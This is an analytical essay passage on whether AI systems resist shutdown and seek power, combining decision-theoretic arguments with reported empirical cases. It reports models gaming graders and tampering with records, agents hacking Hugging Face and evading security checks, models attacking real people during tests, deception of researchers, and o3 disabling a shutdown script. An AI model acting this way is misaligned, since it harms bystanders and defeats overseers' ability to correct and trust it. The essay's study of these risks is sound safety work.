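Suppose the machine is patient enough to care only about the reward in the state where it ends up. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be distributed among the four end states in 24 ways, and OFF gets the 4 in only 6 of them. In the other 18, the machine does best by staying on. If there were a thousand end states and only one was OFF, shutdown would be best in one in every thousand arrangements.

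Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best the machine could do from there:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*\*(*s*) is the largest discounted total reward the machine can get starting from *s*. Subtracting *R*(*s*), the reward for the current state, leaves only the reward the machine can still influence, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, OFF has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The state after "stay on" has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

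A machine tends to avoid shutdown only when its objective counts rewards from later states. If its discount factor γ is 0, it looks only one step ahead. It compares the reward for being in OFF with the reward for being in the state after "stay on", and each is equally likely to be higher.

In the theorems, "most" has a specific meaning. If a reward function's numbers are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting versions favor the action that keeps more options open as favor its rival. This counts every version equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions may be likelier in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to find one that gives no bad incentive. They also assume that the machine behaves optimally and can see the whole state of its world. They conjecture that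 such machines would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower other agents.

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows that the result depends heavily on how the tree is drawn. Suppose we replace OFF with Dreamland, a large network of states that the machine can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland contains ten end states, and A, B and C are the only others, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 10 out of 13 arrangements. By the same reasoning as before, most machines would now choose to enter Dreamland.

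One could reply that a sensible machine would treat all the sheep-counting as much the same and value it accordingly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but notes that accepting it means giving up the style of counting that made shutdown look unlikely. I think the objection to the counting succeeds, but it leaves intact the more modest point that the tasks people give machines mostly concern things outside the machine, which a machine can't do much about once it is off. This is the coffee argument again, which doesn't depend on a theorem about most goals.

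### The 2019 debate

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, started the Facebook exchange. They argued that people associate intelligence with dominance because our primate ancestors used intelligence to gain dominance. Intelligence alone doesn't create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection gave them one, and AI systems did not go through natural selection. Even among intelligent animals, the drive to dominate varies. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate.

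Russell had not predicted a machine that wants to rule for its own sake, which is what these objections argue against. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he argues that it makes no difference whether we build in self-preservation, because the machine will avoid shutdown as a subgoal of whatever objective we do give it. The coffee robot, for example, pressed the button even though nobody had given it a survival instinct.

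LeCun answered that instrumental goals influence behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones. As evidence, he pointed to non-social animals such as orangutans, which don't try to dominate. But for a machine that plans, an instrumental goal matters exactly as much as it helps achieve the final goal. In the coffee problem, disabling the person is worth *p*, which may be anywhere from almost nothing to almost the full value of the task. Orangutans live largely alone and would gain little from ruling other orangutans, so one would expect them not to try on this argument too.

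Zador questioned whether switching off the human is the best solution. He argued that a robot that isn't all-powerful would risk retaliation, perhaps from other robots built to protect people. An all-powerful one would have countless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He compared the murderous plan to solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with 642 and −638, which works but is hardly a natural solution.

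Russell replied that pressing the button is the best solution to the problem as he had defined it, and that changing the problem changes the answer. This is true, but it doesn't show that real machines face his problem. His other reply was better. One of the things he wants to avoid is a robot that prevents anyone from ever switching it off, which the force field would do without hurting anybody. Zador's point about retaliation still holds, because *c* is not zero when people can retaliate.

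LeCun also proposed a second machine, designed only to neutralize the first. He thought that with similar computing power it would win, because specialized machines always beat general ones. Bengio understood Russell to be worried that these defensive machines would have weapons and might also have faulty objectives. LeCun compared them to a police force whose authority covers only AI systems. In Bengio's summary, LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* later concluded that the participants had not significantly changed their minds.

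Russell argues that a superintelligent machine will already have thought of people switching it off and taken steps to prevent it. He writes that the most common response among AI researchers is "we can always just switch it off", but says we can no more do that than beat the Go program AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares.

The comparison with Go leaves out an advantage. Unlike Go players, who start from an empty board, people can design and test the switch before the machine starts acting. They can also run shutdown tests on weaker machines. Russell's answer is convincing against anyone who plans to deal with shutdown only once the machine is more capable than people. His own solution relies on a different kind of objective, which gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off. He and his colleagues studied this in a model called the off-switch game.

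### Useful to have, worth pursuing

Bostrom infers from the usefulness of things like survival and resources that intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow thinks this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire might help him in many ways, but he won't try to become one, because the wealth isn't worth the time it would take and he might well fail. One might object that a superintelligent machine could get what it needs with so few drawbacks that this wouldn't matter. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks would be small is already assuming something about the machine's desires.

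To see what follows without such assumptions, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly chosen desires. The value Sia places on each complete way the world could turn out is drawn independently. Each draw has the same expected value and is as likely to exceed it by any given amount as to fall short by that amount. In any one-off choice between two acts, even between taking over a factory and leaving it alone, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either.

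When Sia has more than two acts to choose from, it is more likely to choose some than others. One bias favours acts that leave less to chance. The value to Sia of an act with a certain result varies as much as a single random draw. The value of an act with two equally likely results is an average of two draws, which varies only about 71% as much if Sia's desires follow a bell curve. The best of many acts usually has an extreme value, so Sia more often chooses acts with certain results. Gallow also finds the bias toward preserving desires and one toward acts that allow more choices later. There is no general bias toward survival, resources, technology or a better mind. If Sia is a new and disruptive kind of agent, keeping it alive may leave more to chance than ending it.

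Tarsney's paper partly replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. It treats each position an agent might be in as a set of lotteries, the probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent could bring about. A destroyed agent has one lottery left, whatever happens without it. A surviving agent could usually get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and could get others as well, so its set is larger. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will even accept a small risk to get it.

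The two philosophers reach different conclusions about survival largely because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow lets Sia's preferences depend on how an outcome came about, so a world without Sia and the same world with Sia sitting idle are different outcomes, and Sia may prefer either. Tarsney treats them as the same outcome. His description suits a machine whose preferences depend only on results, like the coffee robot, while Gallow's may suit a machine trained to act in approved ways, which could become averse to certain acts whatever their results. Tarsney mentions this possibility but explores it little.

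Thorstad divides Bostrom's inference into three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control. Money helps most people, but few rob banks and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly note that a state can seek power without obliterating its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them. Thorstad argues that the case for an AI catastrophe needs the third and most extreme claim, and that a theorem about avoiding shutdown does not establish it.

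However, a machine needs much less power to resist correction than to rule the world, since it only has to keep a few engineers from reaching a switch or changing a file. Whether the result is catastrophic depends on how bad the machine's objective is and how much it can affect, as in the budget example. Thorstad's objection therefore weakens the argument for catastrophe more than the argument for resistance.

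Thorstad also has an objection that applies to both. He values helping an old lady cross the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would rob her. As many arrangements favour robbery as favour helping, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out the other way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would make most arrangements favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. A machine's goals similarly come from training, which Turner and colleagues' model does not include.

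The best reply, which Tarsney's paper suggests, is that random goals represent our ignorance rather than how machines get their goals. Before releasing a powerful machine, developers would need to be very confident that training had removed any tendency to seek power. Tarsney says even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent machine had this tendency would be more than enough to worry about. This shifts the burden of proof onto developers, but it doesn't make 50% a good estimate. Tarsney is unsure whether the tendency will be hard to remove.

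### When resistance is worth the risk

Tarsney's results are weaker for choices in which each option offers something the other lacks. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one of them to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome is certain to succeed from the first position but has a 5/6 chance from the second. If it instead wants only one particular outcome, the second position is better, because it raises the chance of success from 1/3 to 1/2. No ranking of the two positions by power predicts both choices, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict agents' choices for random goals in general.

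The uncertainty largely disappears when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because that ability helps with almost every goal. But this power need not take anything away from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that each would accept whatever any other suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. An off switch is a clear case, since the machine can make sure it stays on only if nobody can turn it off.

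Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a machine expects a utility of *u* if it accepts correction, 1 if it resists and succeeds, and 0 if it resists and fails. Resisting is then worthwhile if its chance of success is greater than *u*. If it would get only 0.2 by cooperating, it should take a one-in-four chance, but if it would get 0.95, it needs to be more than 95% sure. Tarsney therefore expects the appeal of power to predict little about how machines behave in a world where many agents hold each other in check and seeking power is risky, and much more if some machine has a good chance of getting nearly everything.

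Russell expects the chance that resistance succeeds to rise as machines become more capable, which seems right, although LeCun's defensive machines might keep that chance low for a while. The premises that a machine can plan and knows about the switch are also becoming easier to satisfy. The remaining variable is *u*, how much a machine has to lose by resisting. Russell thinks *u* will often be low because he has in mind a machine with a fixed and faulty objective, and a correction is a loss by the standard of that objective. LeCun thinks designers will add terms to the objective that penalize resistance. Thorstad thinks a machine able to learn morality even imperfectly would conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

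Most of the disagreement is about this premise, and decision theory can't settle it. In the coffee problem, the robot's objective is fixed in advance. Turner and colleagues weight every arrangement of rewards equally, and Gallow and Tarsney draw goals at random. Whether a real machine would resist correction depends on which objectives its training produces.

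## Do today's AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend?

Training can give a system an aim that nobody stated, even when the scoring is flawless, because training rewards behaviour and several aims can lead to the same behaviour.

The robot that might be heading for exits or green lamps was an invented example, but researchers had produced real ones by 2022. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a simple video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program often ran past the coin to the end of the level, dodging obstacles skilfully on the way, even though the reward had been correct throughout. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar failure in a program for detecting pneumonia, which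 had learned to recognise the hospital that took the X-ray.

Here, a system has an aim if its behaviour keeps tending towards the same result when circumstances change, whether or not it wants anything the way a person does. The game program's aim was to get to the right.

The usual remedy is to add training tasks in which the rival aims lead to different behaviour, such as levels with the coin in the middle. This works poorly when one of those aims is to score well with the grader, the person or program that gives out the scores. Suppose the grader judges 98 tasks in 100 correctly and, in the other two, rewards a shortcut that the developers would have rejected. A system that does what the developers want passes 98 tasks, while one that does whatever the grader rewards passes all 100. Adding more tasks does not help unless the grader also makes fewer mistakes, and even a perfect grader would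 only give the two systems equal scores.

This doesn't show that real systems seek reward. As Højmark and colleagues note, a model can score well through habits that happen to earn reward, without representing a grader. Experiments are needed to determine whether training produces such habits or something more like an aim.

### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training programme that they knew had weak graders.

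The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It cooperated with people who had harmful plans. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned privately in about half of its answers about appearing better behaved than it was. They also asked it to work on software for detecting cheating, and it tried to sabotage the software 12% of the time.

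The researchers then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated almost all the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues argue that a model trained on human writing has learned to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission to cheat weakens the association.

This gives some support to Russell's suggestion that language models acquire motives from the people they imitate, although here the motives emerged only with reinforcement learning. It also shows the problem with fixing only the faults that people can see. When the researchers added ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved as an agent.

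Because the researchers supplied the knowledge of cheating and chose tasks with weak graders, we can't tell from the experiment how often this happens by accident. Højmark and colleagues describe the changed instruction as a partial remedy that can still leave models with undesirable tendencies.

### Siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues at the safety lab Apollo Research and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, looked directly for reward-seeking. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training.

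The researchers wanted to know whether the model's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader rewarded. They trained these beliefs into the model rather than stating the grader's wishes in the instructions, because a capable model might recognise a test and act accordingly. To do this, they generated thousands of fictional memos, news articles and textbook passages about a world in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leaders, or its users, prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.

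Let *R*₁ be how often a copy does something when it believes the grader favours it, and *R*₂ how often a copy does the same thing when it believes the grader opposes it. The measure of reward-seeking is

Δ = ln(*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)) − ln(*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)).

A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. Using the logarithm of the odds rather than the plain difference between the rates lets researchers compare behaviour that is already very common or very rare with behaviour that is not.

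In one test, the model could complete its task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with a supervisor. The table shows the share of runs in which it broke the promise. Δ is calculated from the two rates.

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

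The model's belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late version. The late version was very honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so anyone who tested it only under that belief would have judged it favorably.

Højmark and colleagues also used morally neutral choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 programming tests, later versions leaned further towards the grader. The results changed less during the run when the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders instead, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more suggestible. When the researchers tried the method on models they had trained to please one party, it identified the right party each time.

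These results are good evidence that training can produce an aim nobody intended, because no one had asked o3 to put its grader above its developers. They are weaker evidence about the products people use, because the saved versions had no safety training, the trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and all the tests involved programming. The measure also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to get something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The second kind would have no reason to keep behaving well once graders could no longer affect it.

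More varied training may not help here as it does in the coin game. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how traits spread in training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more variety favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward.

As a simplified example, suppose the odds that an AI system uses a strategy rise by 1% with each practice session in which the strategy works, and there are 1,000 sessions. If all the sessions use one kind of task, the odds rise about 21,000-fold both for a general strategy and for a trick that works only on that kind of task. If the sessions are split evenly among ten kinds of task, the trick works in only 100 of them and its odds rise about 2.7-fold, while the general strategy's odds still rise about 21,000-fold.

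However, doing what the developers want is also a general strategy, so in this calculation varied training favours it over narrow tricks as much as it favours seeking reward. Which of the two training favours depends on the grader's mistakes. Developers who want the benefits of varied training therefore need graders that are accurate across all of it, which becomes harder as the variety grows. The o3 results fit the prediction, but a single training run can't test it.

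### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can break into software. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other route. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

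About 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and data. The agents gained extensive access to its systems. About 95% of them were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not meant to release, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents also gained full administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters in the days that followed.

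Nobody had asked the agents to do this. It began with a fault in the benchmark. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents stuck on those tasks began to look for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the flags, but they had read a paper about the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found the flags. Most then attacked Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

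METR used an AI model to classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 in helping other agents. (An agent could have several reasons, and METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail.)

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks days earlier, and the attack didn't improve their scores. They acted on what they believed about the scorer, much as o3 did in the promise test, except that here nobody had planted the belief.

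OpenAI's own inquiry found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training reinforced it. If this is right, a faulty score rewarded cheating in training, and the model carried the tendency into a different setting, where it acted against clear instructions. The case would then combine two of the failures that Russell's argument separates. This explanation rests on OpenAI's account, because METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

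The case also supports part of the theory of instrumental goals. Agents acquired access, credentials and information, often without a clear idea of how these would help. Some pursued capabilities because those capabilities might be useful to the group, which is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted about resources.

Their other prediction, self-preservation, did much worse. Agents repeatedly volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help other agents cheat. One that still had a large computing budget reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Bostrom's theory can explain this, because in it survival is useful only so far as it serves a goal, and the other agents had similar goals. The reasoning also fits the earlier calculation about when resistance is worth the risk, since an agent that expects almost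 nothing from following the rules risks almost nothing by breaking them.

The evidence that agents resist human control is more limited. Agents often tried to avoid automated security checks, and they tampered with records of their own actions, but mainly to deceive the scorer. METR found little reasoning about hiding from people. It also found that only three to six agents considered telling a person what was going on, and none did.

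Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical considerations sometimes changed what agents did. OpenAI describes agents that refused to take part, and one agent dropped a plan to email a dataset's owner after another objected that this would be manipulative. Still, more than 90% of the 533 agents already using the message board before the attack joined in. In terms of the coffee problem, *c*, the amount a robot loses by pressing the button, was above zero for these agents but too small to stop most of them.

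Three people had six days to examine about 1,300 transcripts for METR's account, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it gave a misleading picture. The messages themselves provide good evidence of the attack's scale and the agents' interest in the scorer, but the exact counts of motives are less certain.

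### Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6.1 Astra

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) saw similar behaviour when it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents based on several models. It reported in August 2026 that in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions it counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions included an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project and the creation of fake online identities, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

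The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off safeguards against hacking, and had not told them to stay off the internet. At first it did not know how far Mythos 5 believed the scenario was fictional. A model that attacks an imaginary person in an exercise may have no bad aim.

The institute tested this explanation by replaying the scenario, and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When the researchers asked the model separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. In an assessment also published in October, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

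The replay makes simple misunderstanding an unlikely explanation. It seems more likely that the model was trying to finish the challenge and gave little weight to harm it could recognise. The coffee argument applies here too, although no off switch is involved. A system can hurt a bystander without any hostility, because doing so helps with the task.

Anthropic also examined four other incidents, in which Claude models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. These incidents are weaker evidence of the models' aims, because a model that believed its instructions would have thought its targets were simulated.

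OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 for ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, where it was to handle more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). The company cancelled the release in September. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within what it was authorised to do and one on reporting the actions it had taken. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays press reports that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

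These reports do not show whether the model was seeking reward, trying to finish its tasks or doing something else. The case does support the claim that training can give a company's newest model unwanted tendencies even when the company is looking for them. It also supports LeCun's expectation that people will notice faults and correct them, since the tests detected the problem and OpenAI acted on the results.

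### The shutdown tests of 2025

In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research tested whether AI models would resist being shut down, as Russell's coffee argument predicts. It gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still disabled the program in 7 of 100.

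Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the models had conflicting instructions. The models were told to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, but not which instruction took priority. When the researchers told the models that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade later reported that some models interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly instructed not to, though the rate depended heavily on the wording.

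The reply is convincing against the idea that o3 had a drive to survive. It is weaker against Russell's argument, which requires only that a machine put finishing its task ahead of being switched off, as o3 usually did in the original test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that a clear sentence could reverse that priority. This is encouraging, but clear instructions do not always have that effect. ExploitGym's instructions left little doubt about the permitted route, yet the agents discussed the restriction at length while they looked for ways around it.

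### Contrived settings, better models and recognised tests

Showing that models sometimes pursue things nobody asked for is easier than saying how common or lasting the tendency is. Researchers often find it in settings ordinary users will never encounter. MacDiarmid and colleagues chose tasks that were easy to cheat on, and Palisade set up a conflict between a task and a shutdown. The agents in the Hugging Face case had impossible tasks, reduced safeguards and very large computing budgets. OpenAI later built a test of how readily models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the tendency could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions in place.

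It would also be a mistake to count the 700 attackers as 700 separate pieces of evidence. Nearly all were copies of one model, they were reading each other's messages, and a failure in one was likely to recur in the rest. (Anyone who runs many copies of a model takes on the same risk.)

In the Hugging Face case, however, OpenAI was trying to measure hacking skill, not to bring out bad behaviour, and the agents' unauthorised communication had begun during training in May, two months before the attack. The objection that the situation was contrived therefore applies more strongly to the laboratory studies than to this case. But laboratory researchers can change one thing at a time, which investigators of a real incident cannot do.

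Newer models have often done better. OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer Claude models also attacked less often in the AI Security Institute's replays. If developers keep halving the rate, the problem may become manageable, but the number of incidents will not fall if people also give the models twice as much work each time. Newer models are also not always better. GPT-6.1 Astra's two worse results came within weeks of GPT-6 Astra's launch.

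Some of the improvement may not be real. The newer Claude models in the replays also said more often that they were being tested. Højmark and colleagues describe one model that decided to follow the users' wishes because it reasoned that graders would reward this. In another of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test, then wrote the code the user preferred. In both cases, the models may have behaved well only to please the grader.

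A model that recognises a test can also behave worse, if it mistakes real people for part of the exercise. So we cannot tell just from a model's awareness of being tested whether a result makes it look better or worse than it is.

Researchers can partly get around this by looking inside the model. Højmark and colleagues describe work by Anthropic in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the task nor anything the model wrote mentioned grading. Anthropic's researchers also weakened the internal representation of the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5. This changed the model's behaviour and reduced the reward it earned in training, which suggests that some of its success had depended on keeping track of its grader.

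## Does a language model's grasp of human values remove the problem?

When Russell published *Human Compatible*, nobody could tell a computer what "happiness" means. Bostrom had explained why in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Programming languages have no term for happiness, so a programmer who wanted a machine to promote it would have to define it, ultimately in mathematical operators and memory addresses. Bostrom thought it was hopeless to try to code a complete goal for a superintelligent machine this way. He called the task of getting human values into a machine the value-loading problem, and Russell's King Midas argument rests on the same difficulty.

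Today's models don't need the definition. A language model learns what "happiness" means from an enormous number of sentences that use the word, which is roughly how people learn it. Models also cope well when a request's literal wording differs from its purpose. One recently answered a question from an imaginary child who wanted to find the farm where the family dog had gone to live. The model inferred that the dog had died and told the child to ask their parents.

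### The case for optimism

Bostrom feared, in part, that a machine would get its goal while it was still too limited to understand what people meant, and that by the time it understood, it would resist having the goal changed. With language models, the understanding comes first. Pretraining on human text gives them a grasp of human wishes, and developers then train them to act on it, using ordinary words that the models already understand.

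That second step took surprisingly few resources. In 2022, OpenAI used examples of good answers and RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a May 2026 survey of researchers' views, describes how such progress has made some of them more optimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on alignment, and he thinks current strategies will be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, argues that developers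 can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve.

Not everyone has changed their mind. In *The Problem* (2024), the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave its research scientists' view that smarter-than-human AI built this decade would result in "an unprecedented catastrophe". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. These are personal judgements about different events, so they can't usefully be combined, but they show that people who work closely with the same models can draw very different conclusions from them.

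### Would an intelligent machine take orders so literally?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell foresaw part of this in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019). Russell had asked what would happen if a superintelligent climate system, told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, decided to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell objected that he had imagined a machine with vast general abilities but no common sense. She thinks intelligence can't easily be separated from emotions, desires and social judgement. In her view, a machine would develop its objectives along with its intelligence by being embedded in human society, rather than having people insert them, and its values would temper how it pursued them. She admitted that she couldn't prove this.

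Mitchell was right that a broadly capable system would understand the order. Current chatbots can explain that people who want less carbon dioxide also want to be alive to benefit from it. Chatbots learned this from text within a few years of her article, although she had expected general intelligence to take many decades, if not centuries.

Her stronger claim was that humanlike limits and values come with the understanding. She borrowed an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who suggested in 1979 that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast, since people can't use their own neurons to total a grocery bill. For a while he seemed to be right. Russell told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) that language models still couldn't add long numbers correctly, despite millions of examples. Developers got round the problem by letting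 models run other programs, including calculators. A machine can therefore combine a humanlike grasp of language with abilities no person has, and it may also lack virtues that usually accompany such a grasp in people. Even in people, understanding doesn't guarantee virtue, since a confidence trickster needs an excellent understanding of what his victims want.

### Knowing what people want and being moved by it

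Bostrom had already answered objections like Mitchell's in *Superintelligence*, where he argued that a machine might understand that its makers had meant something else and still pursue the goal they gave it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that current systems are like this. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that "their main concern is not our well-being" but achieving whatever goal people give them.

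A little notation helps to separate the two things. Suppose an action would add *b* to a machine's success at its task, and the machine estimates that it would do people an amount of harm *h*. The machine takes the action if

*b* > *w* × *h*,

where *w* is the weight that harm to people carries in its choices. If *b* is 1 and *h* is 10, the machine holds back only if *w* is at least 0.1. Reading more human text makes *h* more accurate, but a machine with a perfect estimate of the harm and a weight of 0.05 will go ahead anyway. Asking a model whether an action is wrong measures *h*. To learn about *w*, researchers have to watch what the model does when behaving well costs it something.

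Claude Mythos 5 showed this gap between knowing what is harmful and avoiding it in the AI Security Institute's replays, where it attacked targets although it often called such attacks harmful when asked. Perhaps it gave harm little weight, or perhaps it didn't consider the harm during the task. InstructGPT supports the same distinction. The original GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger than one InstructGPT model and presumably knew at least as much about people, but it served them less well until OpenAI trained it to do better.

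A model moved by what people want would keep to their wishes even when it believed that its grader rewarded the opposite, which late versions of o3 often did not do. It would accept failing a task when success required harming someone. It would also act sensibly in situations unlike any in its training, where a memorised rule gives no answer. A few agents gave some evidence of this kind when they refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. But a model that only wanted to look good could do any of these things if it recognised that it was being tested.

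Retraining gives another reason to think that understanding and values are separate in these models. In his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) for a Senate forum, Russell called it "trivially easy" to remove the guardrails from models that anyone can download and alter. A model altered this way can still identify harmful requests but no longer refuses them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code without warning the user, and it gave malicious responses in unrelated conversations as well.

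This doesn't prove that the original values were a pretence, because indoctrination can change a decent person too. It's also useful that a model's values can still change, since people may need to correct them. But it does mean that good values have to survive later training. Much of that training now consists of tasks where a program checks the result, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* (2026) argues that this method teaches models to reach the end by any means, including cheating and hiding. That is too strong, since honest methods also get the right result. Still, the optimists' case depends on human text shaping a model's motives, and training on results alone brings back some of what worried people in 2019. The standard example then was AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from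 millions of games against itself, with no contact with human values.

### Training on written principles

Anthropic's constitutional AI is a direct attempt to turn a model's understanding of human values into a motive. Developers write principles in English. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. The developers use these choices to train a scoring model, which supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways. These explanations can help in cases that no rule covers.

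In the budget example, the designers forgot the good *c* and left it unprotected. By contrast, a developer who tells a language model "do not harm third parties" covers thousands of goods without listing them, because the model can infer them. No one could do this with a utility function in 2019.

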